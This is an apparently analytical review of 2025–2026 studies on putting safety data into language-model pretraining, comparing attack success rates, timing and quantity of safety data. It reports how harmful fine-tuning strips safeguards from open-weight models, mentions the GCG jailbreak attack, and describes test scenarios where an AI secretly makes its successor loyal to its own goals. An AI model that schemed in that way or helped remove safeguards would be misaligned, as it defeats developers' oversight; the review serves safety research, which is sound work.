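In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the harmful material but rewrote it. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labeled by GPT-4 and used it to score 600 billion tokens of text from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model then rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain their context and risks, which produced over 100 billion tokens. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a reasoned refusal, then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles on the same moral points.

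They also inserted a warning marker at 5% of token positions in harmful text. When the model writes, a decoding method called SafeBeam considers several possible continuations at once and discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with the marker.

Immediately after pretraining, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11%, compared with 44% for one pretrained on ordinary text. Both then had the same kind of post-training, including refusals, and the paper describes their ASRs afterward as near zero. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the ordinary model's ASR to 38.8%. The paper calls this nearly a quadrupling, so the starting rate must have been closer to 10% than to zero. The table shows the ASR after mathematics training for each type of pretraining text.

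| Pretraining text | ASR after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning markers and SafeBeam | about 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on all of it. Maini and colleagues think that a model with no exposure to harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. The other changes all helped, but each added more safety text as well as a new kind, so the table doesn't show whether the amount or the kind mattered. Placing the markers at 5% of positions gave a lower ASR than 3% or 10%.

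When the researchers introduced the markers only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%. They present this as evidence for starting early, but that model had standard pretraining, so it seems to have lacked the rewritten passages and refusals too.

These gains did not extend to harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* fine-tuned the released safety-pretrained model on harmful examples, and the model's ASR rose above 75%. With SafeBeam, it was still above 60%.

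### When to start

An overlapping group of researchers next asked whether these changes should begin at the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model received the rewritten passages, refusals and markers from the start (0%). Two others trained on safe text only for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens before these were added. A fourth trained on safe text only throughout, which the paper labels 100%.

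The best starting point depended on the decoding method. With ordinary decoding, which picks each token at random from the ten most probable, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. The base model trained on safe text alone was the least safe, as in the earlier result. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the lowest ASR. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at every stage, probably because SafeBeam depends on the model having learned a reliable link between the marker and harmful text. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the markers were present from the start.

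With SafeBeam, models that started on safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining resisted the GCG attack better than the others, including those that started earliest. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted GCG.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety data can teach it more than shallow rules, but they did not test this explanation. Their error ranges for ordinary decoding come from repeated sampling, and they seem to have pretrained only one model for each starting point, so small differences between starting at 0% and at 20% are weak evidence that one is better. Starting early had no obvious downside. Average scores on seven general benchmarks were 37.2% with a start at 0% and 36.1% with safe text alone.

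### Regular judgments about safety

The warning markers in *Safety Pretraining* appear at random positions, sometimes before the harmful words they refer to. *Beyond Safe Data* instead puts a short label after every passage of up to about 100 words. A small classifier marks the passage as safe or unsafe and names the kind of harm if it is unsafe. The text ends after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. The researchers pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in this form, which implies hundreds of millions of labels, and used the same format in post-training.

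The model then checks its own writing as it goes, which addresses the weakness Qi's team found in models trained only to refuse at the start of an answer. When an attack supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, this model resisted better than the ordinary model or Maini's.

To see what pretraining contributed, the researchers trained another model with verdicts only in post-training. It caught 80.4% of unsafe responses. The model trained with verdicts in both stages caught 91.2%, but raised slightly more false alarms. Both still performed well after benign fine-tuning. During harmful fine-tuning, the model with verdicts only in post-training soon stopped producing them, while the other mostly continued.

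This protection depended heavily on measures taken by the company running the model. In the main tests, the researchers mixed about 30 of the model's original post-training examples into the fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin each reply with a verdict. Without those two measures, ASR rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. The paper describes this as a failure in the open-weight setting. Putting the verdicts into pretraining therefore did not solve the problem of people downloading a model to remove its safeguards.

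### Text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many stories and articles about dangerous AI, and a model may learn from them how an AI is expected to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They generated documents in which an AI faces a tempting but harmful option and either rejects or takes it, and added one kind or the other to the pretraining text, at about 1% of the total. They then asked each model to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

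The ordinary base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut this to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Filtering out most text about AI instead helped much less than adding the good examples, lowering the rate from 45% to 31%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6%.

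The difference remained after ordinary post-training with SFT and DPO. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Adding the examples lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. But choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well in a long task, and the test provides little evidence about refusing requests from users.

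Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. Each model's rate of harmful choices stayed roughly the same, whatever its pretraining text. Lower rates survived this training, but the ordinary model's rate also held steady, so the experiment doesn't show that good examples in pretraining made safety more durable. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow harmful training.

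Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a little contrary data could override such documents even in much larger models. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on the documents during midtraining, a short stage at the end of pretraining. The documents described a fictional charter that set rules for sending out trading ships and sometimes required hiring a more expensive crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, that fell to 13%.

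The charter documents contained 190 million tokens, and the contrary examples contained fewer than 100,000. Both versions of the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so a developer who only questioned the model would have missed the change.

The documents also helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated, raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those rules instead of giving worked examples. If safety data behave the same way, describing good conduct in pretraining is a weak substitute for demonstrating it. However, a preference about invented ships may be easier to remove than one that has appeared in many settings since the start of pretraining.

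### Timing or quantity

Putting safety data into pretraining usually means using far more of it, so the gains could come from the amount instead of the timing. The pretraining studies added between ten and several thousand times the roughly 18 million tokens of safety data in Olmo 3 Think's SFT stage.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of when to add safety data in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They had a language model write first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, applying a written set of values to each document. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and totaled 2.7 billion tokens. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in midtraining. Both models had identical post-training.

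Among models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the one with early reflections followed the written values more closely. It also made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, where late reflections brought no improvement over having none. But late reflections were at least as good for resisting jailbreaks. The timing of safety data therefore matters even when the amount is fixed. The models were tested straight after post-training, so these results can't show which timing holds up better under later fine-tuning.

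The table compares the amounts in each study.

| Study | Largest model | Safety text before post-training | Multiple of 18 million tokens | Equal amounts early and late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7B | Over 100 billion tokens | Over 5,000 | No |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7B | Less with a later start | – | No |
| *Beyond Safe Data* | 4B | Hundreds of millions of verdicts | – | No |
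| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | 5.5 billion or 500 million tokens | About 300 or 28 | Only between two late stages |
| Minder and colleagues | 3B | 2.7 billion tokens | 150 | Yes |
| Baines and colleagues | 110B | 190 million tokens in the main test | 11 | Late only |

Tice's experiment suggests that quantity can matter surprisingly little. After post-training, the model that had 5.5 billion tokens of good examples spread throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time. A model given one-eleventh as much data, 500 million tokens added at the very end of pretraining, did so 15.2% of the time. A developer could add the smaller amount to an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

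In Sam's study, models that started on safety data later also saw less of it, as the paper acknowledges. The paper argues that timing must matter too, because models with more safety data were not consistently safer. This shows that more safety data isn't always better, but the same pattern could appear without any effect of timing if safety were highest at some intermediate amount.

Experiments outside safety also tend to favour introducing specialised data early. Models learn material such as symbolic music better when it makes up a small share of pretraining and is used again in fine-tuning than when it appears only in fine-tuning, even if fine-tuning repeats it for as long as that helps. They also forget less of their general knowledge. This works well with a few hundred million tokens of specialised text. With only tens of millions, a long pretraining run repeats the text too often,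 and adding it near the end can work better. A typical post-training safety set is closer to that smaller size, so moving it to the start of pretraining probably wouldn't bring the same benefit.

It is also unclear how these effects change with model size. In Minder's experiments, the advantage of early reflections in the moral dilemmas was about 4 points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger one, but the larger model also had five times as much pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Among those given the verdicts only in post-training, larger models were better at recognising unsafe text, and closed part of the gap with models given the verdicts in pretraining.
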